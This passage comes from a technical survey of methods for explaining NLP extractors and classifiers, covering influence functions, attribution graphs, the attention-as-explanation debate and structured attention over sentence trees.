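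When a model gives probabilities, one must also choose which probability to explain. Some recognizers label every word in order and give a probability to each complete labeling of the sentence. Suppose one gives 45 percent to "Bank of America" as an organization, 50 percent to "America" alone as a place, and 5 percent to "Bank of" as an organization followed by "America" as a place. The marginal probability that "America" belongs to an organization, summed over all labelings, is 0.45. The conditional probability, given that "Bank of" is labeled as an organization, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A word that determines whether "Bank" begins a name could halve the marginal probability without changing the conditional one.

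When a language model writes the record as text, there may be no score for an item at all. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, theirs is the average log-probability of the original output's ℓ tokens (words or pieces of words):

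(1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens, input)

An average over a whole record can hide a large effect on one token. Suppose a record has 20 tokens and one of them states the entity's type. Erasing one input word cuts the probability of the type token to a tenth, which lowers the average log-probability by 0.115. Erasing another word does not change the probability of the type token but cuts the probability of each of the other 19 tokens by 15 percent, which lowers the average by 0.154. The second word ranks higher, although only the first affects the type.

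Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the choice of scalarizer affected results in summarization and question answering. Rankings based on the model's own log-probabilities clearly differed from those based on text similarity. The log-probability rankings held up best across different ways of scoring them. Yet when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, significantly more thought a similarity measure better explained how the model had produced its text. They could see only the text and the highlights, so their judgments are evidence about plausibility.

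One can give a language model a record it did not write and measure the probability the model assigns to it. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) describe a software toolkit of the same name that allows this and also offers contrastive differences as a target. They caution that the results have limits when the supplied text is very unlike what the model would normally write.

### Linking groups of words to groups of outputs

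Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for links between all the input words and all the output words, instead of choosing one output in advance. They treated the model as a black box and worked in three steps.

The first step is to generate variations of the input. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs it, does this by slightly altering the vector before reconstruction. From "Students said they looked forward to his class", it produces "Students said they looked forward to his history". Larger alterations also produce nonsense such as "What said they can miss them as too".

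The second step runs the model on every variation. For each word yⱼ of the original output, a logistic regression then estimates how its appearance depends on which of the original input words remain:

P(yⱼ appears) = σ(Σᵢ θᵢⱼ zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if input word i is still present and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient θᵢⱼ estimates the link between input word i and output word j, and a Bayesian fit gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty.

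The third step treats the coefficients as the weights of lines between input and output words and divides the resulting graph into groups. It cuts as little weight as possible, allowing for the uncertainty in each line. Groups with the weakest ties to the rest come first.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola checked the method on cases with known answers. On a pronouncing dictionary, it matched letters to sounds with an error rate about ten points higher than that of a specialized alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. They also added "However" to about 6,000 English sentences whose French versions used informal forms such as "tu", then trained an English–French translator on data that included them. For a new sentence starting with "However", the method linked that word strongly to "tu". When they removed "However", the translation became formal, which confirms the link, at least for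 that sentence.

To apply the method to an extractor, one could treat each returned entity or relation as an output word. The method runs the complete system, so its data would include the decoder's effects. But the regressions cover only items in the original output, so the graph would leave out the bank, which is missing from that output. Even if a regression were added for the bank, a negative coefficient for "left" would not show whether the verb lowered the bank's score or raised the country's.

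Separate regressions also can't represent the rule that the decoder must choose only one of the two spans. *SOInter* (2022) allows for correlations among outputs when it selects the input features that matter for one of them, but a list of features doesn't identify the rule that excluded an item. Like heat maps, the regressions work poorly for facts that depend on two sentences together, because they have no term for a combination.

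### Tracing a label to the training data

An error may come from the training data. In a standard newswire dataset, annotators often labeled the city in a soccer club's name as a location, and models trained on it make the same mistake with clubs such as Manchester United. An explanation based on the words in the new sentence would not reveal this cause.

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were absent. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, adapted them to single segments, so that one can ask which labeled words in the training data most affected the label of one name. The exact answer requires removing a training segment's labels, retraining the model, and measuring the change in its loss on the new segment. Since nobody can afford to do that for every segment, they approximate it by

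influence = −g_new · H⁻¹ · g_train

where each g is the gradient of a segment's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the conditional probability described above, with the labels of the surrounding words held fixed.

On a small linear model, where retraining was practical, the approximation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true changes. For their transformer, they simplified it further by leaving out H and using only the last layer's parameters, so the retraining check doesn't directly support the version they used there.

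Other tests do support it. Jain and colleagues planted an artificial token in the training data, and the model then labeled whatever followed that token as a person. For every test case, segment influence ranked a word next to the planted token as most influential. Influence computed for whole training examples ranked an affected example first only 26.3 percent of the time.

They also studied medical abstracts in which crowd workers had inconsistently included dosages in the names of treatments. Segment influence retrieved a pair of conflicting examples for 97.9 percent of the test errors, compared with 35.4 percent for whole-example influence. A simple search for similar words with conflicting labels retrieved a pair for 87.5 percent, so much of the benefit comes from looking at segments instead of whole sentences. But someone had to suspect an inconsistency before running the search, whereas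 influence retrieved both conflicting examples without that prior suspicion.

The method doesn't identify which words in the new sentence mattered, and it needs a model that can compute conditional probabilities for parts of its output. Storage is also an obstacle, since Jain and colleagues estimate that the newswire dataset would need about 240 gigabytes for all segments, or 9 gigabytes for single words. To explain the missing bank, one could compute the influences on both spans' scores and subtract them, which might identify training sentences that favored "America" as a place. But training examples can't explain the ban on overlaps, which a programmer wrote into the decoder.

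### Influence through earlier output

A language model that generates its records as text also uses its earlier output as input. Suppose it is given the orchestra passage and outputs first that Riddarhuset is in Stockholm and then that its country is Sweden. Sentence 4 may affect "Sweden" only through the word "Stockholm" in the output. A method that measures only direct effects from the passage would miss this influence.

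Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect effects with a method called CAGE. They apply an ordinary attribution method to each generated token or sentence, scoring everything that came before it, including earlier output. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. The results form a matrix A of direct influences, and the total influence along all paths is

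Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. With invented numbers, say that "Sweden" gets 0.7 of its influence from the generated word "Stockholm" and 0.3 from sentence 1, while "Stockholm" gets 0.9 from sentence 4 and 0.1 from sentence 1. The share of sentence 4 in "Sweden" is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and that of sentence 1 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Direct attribution would have given sentence 4 nothing.

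Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on math problems, multi-step questions, and copying facts from a list, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted sentences from the prompt in order of the credit each received and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, which covered five attribution methods and two ways of scoring the deletions. The average improvement was 11 percent on the questions and fact lists and 16 percent on the math problems. Some improvements were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 on a score where lower is better.

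The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40 percent, comes from a different test, which measures how evenly an explanation spreads credit over the sentences needed to solve a math problem. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the deletion tests because it assumes that a model should rely about equally on each required sentence.

None of these tasks involved filling in a database record, though the mechanism should matter there whenever one field depends on another. CAGE gives the same result as the older method if the output is a single token or sentence. It also assumes that influence passes along each path in fixed proportions, which Walker and Ewetz present as a simplification of the network's computation.

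Setting negative scores to zero removes effects like the one that explained the missing bank, where "left" counted against it. Walker and Ewetz did this because negative values made the totals cancel out or explode, and the versions that allowed them generally did worse in their tests. A drawback of the rescaling is that every token's shares add up to one, so a closing bracket that the input hardly affected distributes as much credit as a name copied directly from the text.

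Some systems also force a language model to follow a fixed format by blocking any token that would break the format. If it permits only "person" and "place" as types, the model may write "place" for a bank because "organization" is unavailable. CAGE would still divide the credit for "place" among the words of the passage, because its graph has no node for the restriction.

*CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) does take such constraints into account, for systems in which a neural network passes its predictions to an optimization solver. It searches for a similar and plausible input that would have led to a different solution. For the missing bank, a comparable explanation might be the sentence "Maria joined Bank of America in June", if that version made the bank appear. This would show the user a change that works with the actual decoder, but not whether the new verb had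 raised the bank's score or lowered the country's.

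## Tests that alter attention weights

One way to test whether attention weights explain a trained network's output is to overwrite them, keep the text the same, and see whether the output changes. Three papers from 2019 did this in different ways. Their conclusions seem contradictory, partly because they tested different claims. Most of their models were classifiers, which return a single label.

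### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of importance. They also expected the prediction to change when those weights were replaced with very different ones. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, produces a vector for each word and combines the vectors using attention weights. A single layer then computes the answer. They trained it to judge film reviews, detect diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions about news articles and decide whether one sentence follows from another, among other tasks.

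To test the first property, they used Kendall's τ to compare the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 therefore means that the measures agree on 70 percent of pairs. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about sports to 0.47 on the diabetes task. Between attention and leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

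Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth. They also conceded that the many irrelevant words in a long text are ranked more or less at random, which lowers τ, so attention might still agree with the other measures about the few words at the top. The same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but on nearly all the datasets those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

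Results from a simpler model point to a possible cause. That model processed each word separately, and its average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. In the recurrent model, the vector at a word's position can contain information from the whole text. The attention weight applies to that vector, but a heat map displays the weight over the word.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the vectors fixed. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive. When they shuffled the weights 100 times, the median change in the score was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (or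 0.05 for question answering). For this review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the score was still 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts.

The main exception was the diabetes task, for summaries that the model classified as diabetic. A few words identify the disease almost with certainty, and moving attention weight away from them changed the output.

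These results show that a completely different heat map can go with the same output, so a heat map can't be said to show *the* reason for a prediction. The original weights may still have played a part in it. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

### Why the output can stay almost the same

Suppose a text has only two words, and the final layer projects their vectors to 2.0 and 1.8. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.98, which σ converts to a probability of 0.88. Swapping the weights gives a total of 1.82 and a probability of 0.86. The heat map now highlights the other word, but the prediction has hardly changed.

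Moving an amount m of weight from one vector to another changes the total by m times the difference between their projections, in this case 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With more words, the change is at most the amount of weight moved times the gap between the highest and lowest projections. If the second word's projection had been −1.8, the same swap would have cut the probability from 0.83 to 0.19. So when large changes in the weights have little effect on a total, a likely reason is that the vectors have similar projections.

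A recurrent encoder makes this likely because it mixes information from different words before attention pools them. Mohankumar and colleagues gave this explanation for LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in the 2019 dispute. They found that the word vectors in LSTMs were so similar that the choice of weights mattered little (cited in Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*).

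A test that compares only probabilities will understate the effect of the weights whenever a prediction is very confident, so log-odds would be a better measure. If the two projections are 6 and 5, the same swap lowers the total from 5.9 to 5.1, a change five times as large as before. But the probability only falls from 0.997 to 0.994, which is well within the tolerance of 0.01.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

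Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the more modest claim that attention correctly ranks the vectors it pools, whatever information they contain. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran only the final layer. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the star ratings of films, products and businesses.

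Removing the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near-ties, which is evidence that attention is a rough guide to importance. But in the models that pool sentences with a recurrent encoder, removing the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged in at least 84 percent of documents, even though these models usually pool ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contain enough information to identify the class.

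They then removed vectors one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight did better still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the documents. In all 16, it beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as attention beat it.

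The two-word example suggests why. The derivative of the total with respect to a word's weight is that word's projection, 2.0 or 1.8, which a heat map of attention leaves out. Multiplying the weight by the gradient gives the word's whole contribution, and ranking by this product often required slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradients alone.

The encoder strongly affected these results too. With a recurrent encoder over all the words of a document, Serrano and Smith often had to remove most of the vectors before the predicted class changed. They had to remove far fewer with an encoder that mixes only a few neighboring words, and fewer still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. The results refute the claim that high weights reliably identify a smallest set of vectors needed for the decision, at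 least in models with an encoder. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that a higher weight tends to mean a larger effect.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without requiring that any trained attention layer could produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so an adversary can adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that this worked. They also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that finding a second doesn't make the first false.

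They proposed four tests of their own. The first checked whether a task needs attention at all, by retraining the models with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. They dropped the last two tasks as useless for settling the dispute. Dropping them removed some of the original evidence, including the lowest correlations, which came from the sports posts.

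Next they trained the same model from eight different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable for single sentences from film reviews. They varied a lot for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so a large difference between original and adversarial weights is less remarkable there. This variation could also count against attention as an explanation, since a different random seed would have given users a different heat map.

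In the third test, they trained adversaries as complete models. Each one had to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's, using the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

The first term is the difference between the two models' output probabilities, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. On film reviews, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the two models' probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average. Their attention weights had a divergence of 0.405, on a scale that runs to about 0.69. There were comparable adversaries for the other four datasets. These adversaries were less extreme than the ones built separately for each text, but they are a stricter confirmation of the original finding because a single trained model produces all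 the alternative weights.

Attention may still explain each model's predictions. To conclude that it doesn't, one must assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But the adversary has different parameters and may depend on different words.

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small model that processes each word on its own, and forced it to pool the words with weights taken from elsewhere. If the weights identify useful words, they should help it. The F1 scores were:

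| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the small model more than weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights did badly on three of the four tasks. On diabetes, this was partly because the adversary was a worse classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. But the adversaries for the two film tasks were about as accurate as the original models, and their weights still did badly.

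This result refutes the claim that trained attention weights are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a word can help predict the label even if the recurrent model didn't rely on it. The recurrent model also processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so the weights could give the small model some information about its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the existence of adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in attention, but they thought attention could still provide plausible explanations.

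### Heavy weights that count against the answer

Softmax attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supports a prediction or counts against it. Suppose a relation extractor reads "Maria left Bank of America in June" to decide whether the bank is her employer. "Left" has a weight of 0.6 and a projection of −1 onto the relation's score, while the other words share a weight of 0.4 and each have a projection of 3. The total is −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, a probability of 0.65, so the extractor returns the relation. Removing "left" and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the total to 3 and the probability to 0.95. A heat map of the original weights would highlight "left" most strongly, and a reader could mistake the strongest evidence against the relation for the main reason the extractor returned it.

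Liu and colleagues designed their faithfulness violation test to detect this. It takes the input feature x* that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the model's confidence in its prediction ŷ changes when that feature is removed:

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

If the explanation gave the feature a positive weight but ΔC is negative, or the reverse, it has the direction wrong and counts as a violation. They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets for text classification, question answering and questions about images. To limit the effect of any one way of removing a feature, they averaged over deleting it, masking it and setting its attention to zero.

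Most of the methods had many violations, and those that give only positive scores, such as raw attention, did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which can be negative, greatly reduced violations. Liu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness did not detect these violations. A test that compares only the sizes of effects will miss an explanation that is right about how much a word matters but wrong about the direction. Liu and colleagues' test, however, checks only the top-ranked feature of each explanation, so it does not assess the rest of the heat map.

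### From classifiers to extractors

None of these experiments tested a model that extracts a set of entities or relations. Jain and Wallace limited their study to unstructured outputs, and Serrano and Smith warned that counting changed decisions would be too crude for tasks with a very large number of possible outputs, where almost anything might change the decision. The closest task was answering questions about news articles by choosing one of the entities named in the article, much as in slot filling. The correlation between attention and gradients was low on this task (0.20). But Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that shuffling the weights changed the output much more on this task than on the two-class ones.

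How much of the criticism applies to an extractor depends on what comes before and after its attention layer. The relation extractor of Lin and colleagues encodes each sentence separately, so the weight on a sentence concerns only that sentence, and it has a single linear layer after the attention. In this it resembles the simple models whose attention did better in these tests. Its weights may still be far from unique. If three sentences all state that Bill Gates founded Microsoft, their vectors should have similar projections, and attention could shift from one to another with little effect on the output. This would not matter to someone who only wants a sentence that supports the fact.

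In Lee and colleagues' coreference model, altering the attention weights would not change the two boundary vectors, so it could affect only part of the scoring networks' input. This is consistent with the small loss of accuracy they found when they removed the attention mechanism, a test roughly similar to the equal-weights test.

Anyone who repeats these tests on an extractor should also record margins instead of counting changed outputs. In the earlier example, "America" beat "Bank of America" by a margin of 0.25 in log-odds. A change of 0.3 from altered weights would be enough to reverse that decision, but if the margin were 3, a change of 2 would leave the output the same and the count would miss it.

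Extractors built on transformers are harder to read. Giorgi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction Using Pre-trained Language Models*, based theirs on BERT, a transformer that had already learned from large amounts of text. BERT produces a vector for each word, and a small network uses it to label the word as part of an entity or not. The model then combines each word's vector with a vector for its predicted label. To find relations, it takes the last word of each entity and scores every pair with

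x₁ᵀU x₂ + W(x₁ ‖ x₂) + b

where x₁ and x₂ are vectors derived from the two words, and U, W and b are learned. Giorgi and colleagues call this step an attention mechanism, following earlier work, but it returns scores for relations and not weights for a sum. The actual attention weights are inside BERT, whose base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head is a separate attention computation with its own weights, so there are 144 heat maps for one sentence, and several further steps separate them from the relation scores.

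Most of this extractor's parameters come from BERT's original training. A pattern in the heat maps, such as each word attending to the next one, could therefore come from that training too. To connect the pattern with relation extraction, one would at least have to compare heat maps from before and after BERT was trained on that task. Even a pattern that appeared only afterwards would need a further test, such as altering the attention weights, to show that it affects which relations the model extracts.

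OSLAT, a 2022 transformer that finds medical conditions in patient records, selects spans directly by their attention weights. The user supplies the name of a condition, the model computes an attention weight between that name and each word of the record, and the words with weights above a threshold become the extracted span. Moving a weight across the threshold changes the extraction by definition. The weights therefore show exactly where the model located the condition, but not why it chose those words. An incorrect span would also have high weights, and a clinician would have to look for the reason in the vectors that produced them.

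### Altered attention in generative models

Many extractors are now language models that write their records as text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) altered attention in four small language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens before each softmax, in every layer and head. The largest constant raised the average attention on them by 16 to 24 percent.

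If increasing attention were enough to improve the use of earlier text, the models should have improved. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call that result preliminary. They also verified the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens, so it may have been smaller at the distances where they found no benefit.

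Adding a comma at a likely clause boundary disturbed predictions less than inserting a random word. In GPT-2 over 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with the comma and by 0.029 with a random word. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the network computes at their positions rather than how much attention they receive. The comparison is suggestive but confounded, because they inserted the random words at random positions instead of at the clause boundaries.

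Another of their experiments is close to slot filling. They gave the models four similar sentences with invented names and checked whether the right name scored higher than the other three. Over a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 percent of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5 percent. They present this as evidence that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict retrieval. But they also measured a smaller decline in OPT (82 percent, compared with 90 percent), so the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved more names. The experiment with altered weights better supports their conclusion.

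*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention weights, without altering them, in language models that had been told not to use a certain word. Where the pull toward the word was strong, the models' average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when they used the word anyway and 0.012 when they avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, so someone looking at the attention weights could not have told whether a model had followed the instruction.

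Attention has done better in some recent comparisons. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) measured comprehensiveness by how often removing the highlighted words changed the prediction. They tested BERT and BART, a transformer of similar size, on fact-checking and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For BERT, attention gave the best highlights of single words. Attention also did better than integrated gradients overall, but no method had a clear advantage when the researchers kept only the highlighted words.

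Results depend heavily on which attention head one examines. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlights reveal if an answer came from a passage or from the model's memory. The test used five models of up to 7 billion parameters and questions for which the source of the answer was known. In one, a passage falsely states that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, since the answer it had memorised was Newport.

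Attention weights from an influential head in the last layer helped very little, removing about 9 percent of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues did better with a method called MechLight, which searches all the layers for the head that most raises the score of the model's answer over the rival answer, then displays that head's attention. This removed about 16.5 percent. Deleting words one at a time removed about 19.8 percent, but the results were erratic. When the task was to identify which of two passages with conflicting answers the model had used, MechLight did better than deleting words, by 24.9 percent to 17.9.

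The figures are modest, and the highlights became less accurate as the passages grew longer. Both attention-based methods also tended to favor the first of two long passages, whichever one the model had used. But the improvement fits Serrano and Smith's results for the product of weight and gradient. Attention weights are more informative once a separate calculation has linked them to the output.

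The poor last-layer weights had nevertheless scored well on standard tests of faithfulness. Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes both of these studies and argues that researchers should evaluate highlights for the specific use they intend. This still has to be done for extraction, as nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 tests on a dedicated extractor.

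### Interpreting a test on an extractor

Suppose an extractor with word-level attention returns Sweden as the country of Riddarhuset and puts most of its weight on "Stockholm". An engineer sets that weight to zero, rescales the others, and still gets Sweden. This shows that the answer didn't depend on giving weight to that one vector, but not whether the word "Stockholm" mattered. The encoder may have already copied information about the word into the neighboring vectors, or the model may have used the ending "-huset" and never needed the city, and the test gives the same result in both cases.

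If the answer had changed, the engineer would have learned that the final step needed that vector, given all the others. That would be better evidence about the computation than a heat map provides. But the vector might have mattered because of something the encoder had added from another sentence, rather than because of the word "Stockholm". The model might also have failed only because such weights never occurred in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to reduce that risk, but rescaling can't eliminate it. The engineer has to change the text to find out whether the extractor needs the word itself.

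## Structured attention and the trees it induces

An ordinary heat map shows how much weight each sentence receives, but not how the sentences relate to each other. For the Riddarhuset record, a reader would want to see whether the model connected sentence 4 with sentence 1. Structured attention seems to show this. While learning its task, the model also learns a tree over the words or sentences, without any annotated trees, and uses the strength of each link as an attention weight.

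In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) treated the softmax weights of ordinary attention as probabilities of picking each item, so that the weighted sum is the average result of a random pick. They replaced the single item with a whole structure, such as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root has another word as its parent. The attention weight on a link is then its marginal probability, which is the total probability of all the trees that contain it.

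### From scores to edge probabilities

Kim and colleagues' trees had no crossing links, and their algorithm was slow on long texts. *Learning Structured Text Representations* (Liu and Lapata, 2017) allowed links to cross and used a matrix inversion that ran 10 to 20 times faster, which made it practical to build trees over the sentences of a document.

The network gives each ordered pair of sentences (i, j) a score for i being the parent of j, and each sentence a score for being the root. Exponentiating these scores gives positive weights, Aᵢⱼ for edges and ρᵢ for roots. A tree's weight is its root weight multiplied by all its edge weights, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all trees. Five sentences allow 625 trees, but 20 sentences allow about 5 × 10²⁴, too many to add up one by one.

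The matrix-tree theorem gives the total as a determinant. One builds a matrix with −Aᵢⱼ in row i and column j, and the sum of all edge weights leading into j at position j on the diagonal. The root weights then replace the first row. The determinant is the total weight of all trees, and the inverse matrix M gives each edge's probability:

P(i → j) = Aᵢⱼ Mⱼⱼ − Aᵢⱼ Mⱼᵢ

with the first term left out if j = 1 and the second left out if i = 1.

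We can check this by hand for a document with two sentences. Let the root weights be 3 and 1, and both edge weights 2. The tree with sentence 1 as root has weight 3 × 2 = 6, and the tree with sentence 2 as root has weight 1 × 2 = 2, so the edge 1 → 2 has probability 6/8 = 0.75. The matrix has rows (3, 1) and (−2, 2), and its determinant is 6 + 2 = 8. M₂₂ is 3/8, so the formula also gives 2 × 3/8 = 0.75.

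If each sentence chose its parent separately, with the root as one option, the edge 1 → 2 would have probability 2/3 and the edge 2 → 1 would have probability 2/5. With probability 4/15, each sentence would be the other's parent, which is not a tree. Requiring a tree changes the edge probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

The drawback is that an edge's probability no longer depends only on the sentences competing to be one sentence's parent. If the root weight of sentence 1 rises from 3 to 9, the two trees have weights 18 and 2, and the probability of the edge 1 → 2 rises to 0.9 although its own weight is still 2. In a longer document, changing any score can change the probability of an edge elsewhere. A thick line between two sentences therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected a close relation between them.

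Drawings of these trees also leave out information, because they usually show only the most probable structure, while the network uses the marginal probabilities of all the links. One of Kim and colleagues' models had to choose a chain of three supporting facts from a list of nine. Its most probable chain was correct but had a probability of only 0.056, and the next two chains had 0.036 each.

### A correct tree, a useful tree and an explanation

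Researchers have made three kinds of claims about induced trees, and each needs its own evidence. A tree may match the structure a linguist would assign to the text, make the model more accurate, or show what a prediction relied on.

The chain of facts came from an experiment on short artificial stories labeled with the facts needed for each answer. Structured attention selected exactly the right facts for 53.7 percent of the questions, compared with 39.6 percent for ordinary attention, but their accuracy in answering was nearly the same, at 81.0 and 81.4 percent. On a set of simple deductions, three versions of the model answered every question correctly while selecting the right facts 51, 59 and 90 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues observed that on many of the tasks a model needs only the first or last fact. A model can therefore select all the right facts but use only one of them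 to answer.

They also tested how well the models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 86.8 percent with structured attention, 86.2 with ordinary attention and 85.8 with neither. When they first trained the tree layer on parsed sentences, which made its trees more grammatical, accuracy was 86.5 percent, slightly lower than when the layer learned its own trees from scratch.

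In Liu and Lapata's classification of reviews and political speeches, structured attention raised accuracy over ordinary attention by 0.7 to 1.2 points. They described the induced structures as "interpretable and meaningful". Their evidence was that sentence trees from a separate task shared 38.7 percent of their links with a standard parser's trees, and that the printed document trees looked sensible. Both are comparisons with human ideas about text, so they concern plausibility.

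### A graph inside a relation extractor

Nan, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning with Latent Structure Refinement for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, used the matrix-tree computation in an extractor. It works as follows:

1. An encoder reads each sentence separately. The model makes one node for every mention of an entity, one for every entity (the average of its mentions), and one for every word on the shortest grammatical path between mentions in a sentence.
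2. The matrix-tree computation turns scores for pairs of nodes into a matrix A of edge probabilities, which serves as the document's graph.
3. A graph convolution updates every node with a weighted sum of the others, uᵢ′ = ReLU(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W uⱼ + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Several such layers let information travel along several links.
4. The model computes a new graph from the updated nodes and repeats the convolution. Nan and colleagues call this refinement.
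5. A classifier takes the final vectors of two entities and gives each relation type a probability.

With BERT as the encoder, the extractor reached an F1 of 59.05 on the DocRED test set, compared with 53.92 for the best earlier model. A version with a simpler encoder scored 55.17 on the development data, but only 51.91 without structure induction and 54.42 with one fewer round of refinement. Using more than two rounds lowered the score. The extractor's lead over other models tended to be larger for facts that cross sentences. These results are good evidence that the graph makes the extractor more accurate.

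Nan and colleagues offer one case study of the graph as an explanation. The extractor had to relate Japan to World War II. Between the first and second graph, the score linking the war to "Japan" rose from 0.09 to 0.41, and the extractor found the relation. According to the caption, these scores are multiplied by 1,000, so 0.41 would be an edge probability of about 0.0004. The extractor also gave "New Ireland" a high score and wrongly returned a relation between it and the war. Both outcomes fit the idea that the extractor's predictions depend on its graph, but nobody tested this by changing an edge.

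### Where information can avoid the graph

The orchestra passage shows several ways this extractor's graph could mislead a reader. Stockholm appears in sentences 1 and 4, and its entity node is the average of the two mentions, so one vector combines information from both evidence sentences before the model computes any edge. The encoder has also mixed information between words within each sentence, so the node for "Riddarhuset" may already contain information about "Stockholm".

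The "-huset" shortcut could be hard to spot in the graph. Riddarhuset has a single mention, so its mention node and its entity node start with the same vector. One link between these nodes would be enough to carry information about the name towards the classifier, and a reader would see the link as routine and harmless.

Refinement makes the links even harder to interpret, because the second graph connects nodes that have already exchanged information. A link to "Stockholm" in that graph may carry information that "Stockholm" received from "Sweden" in the first round. As with ordinary attention, the weight on a link only partly determines what a node contributes.

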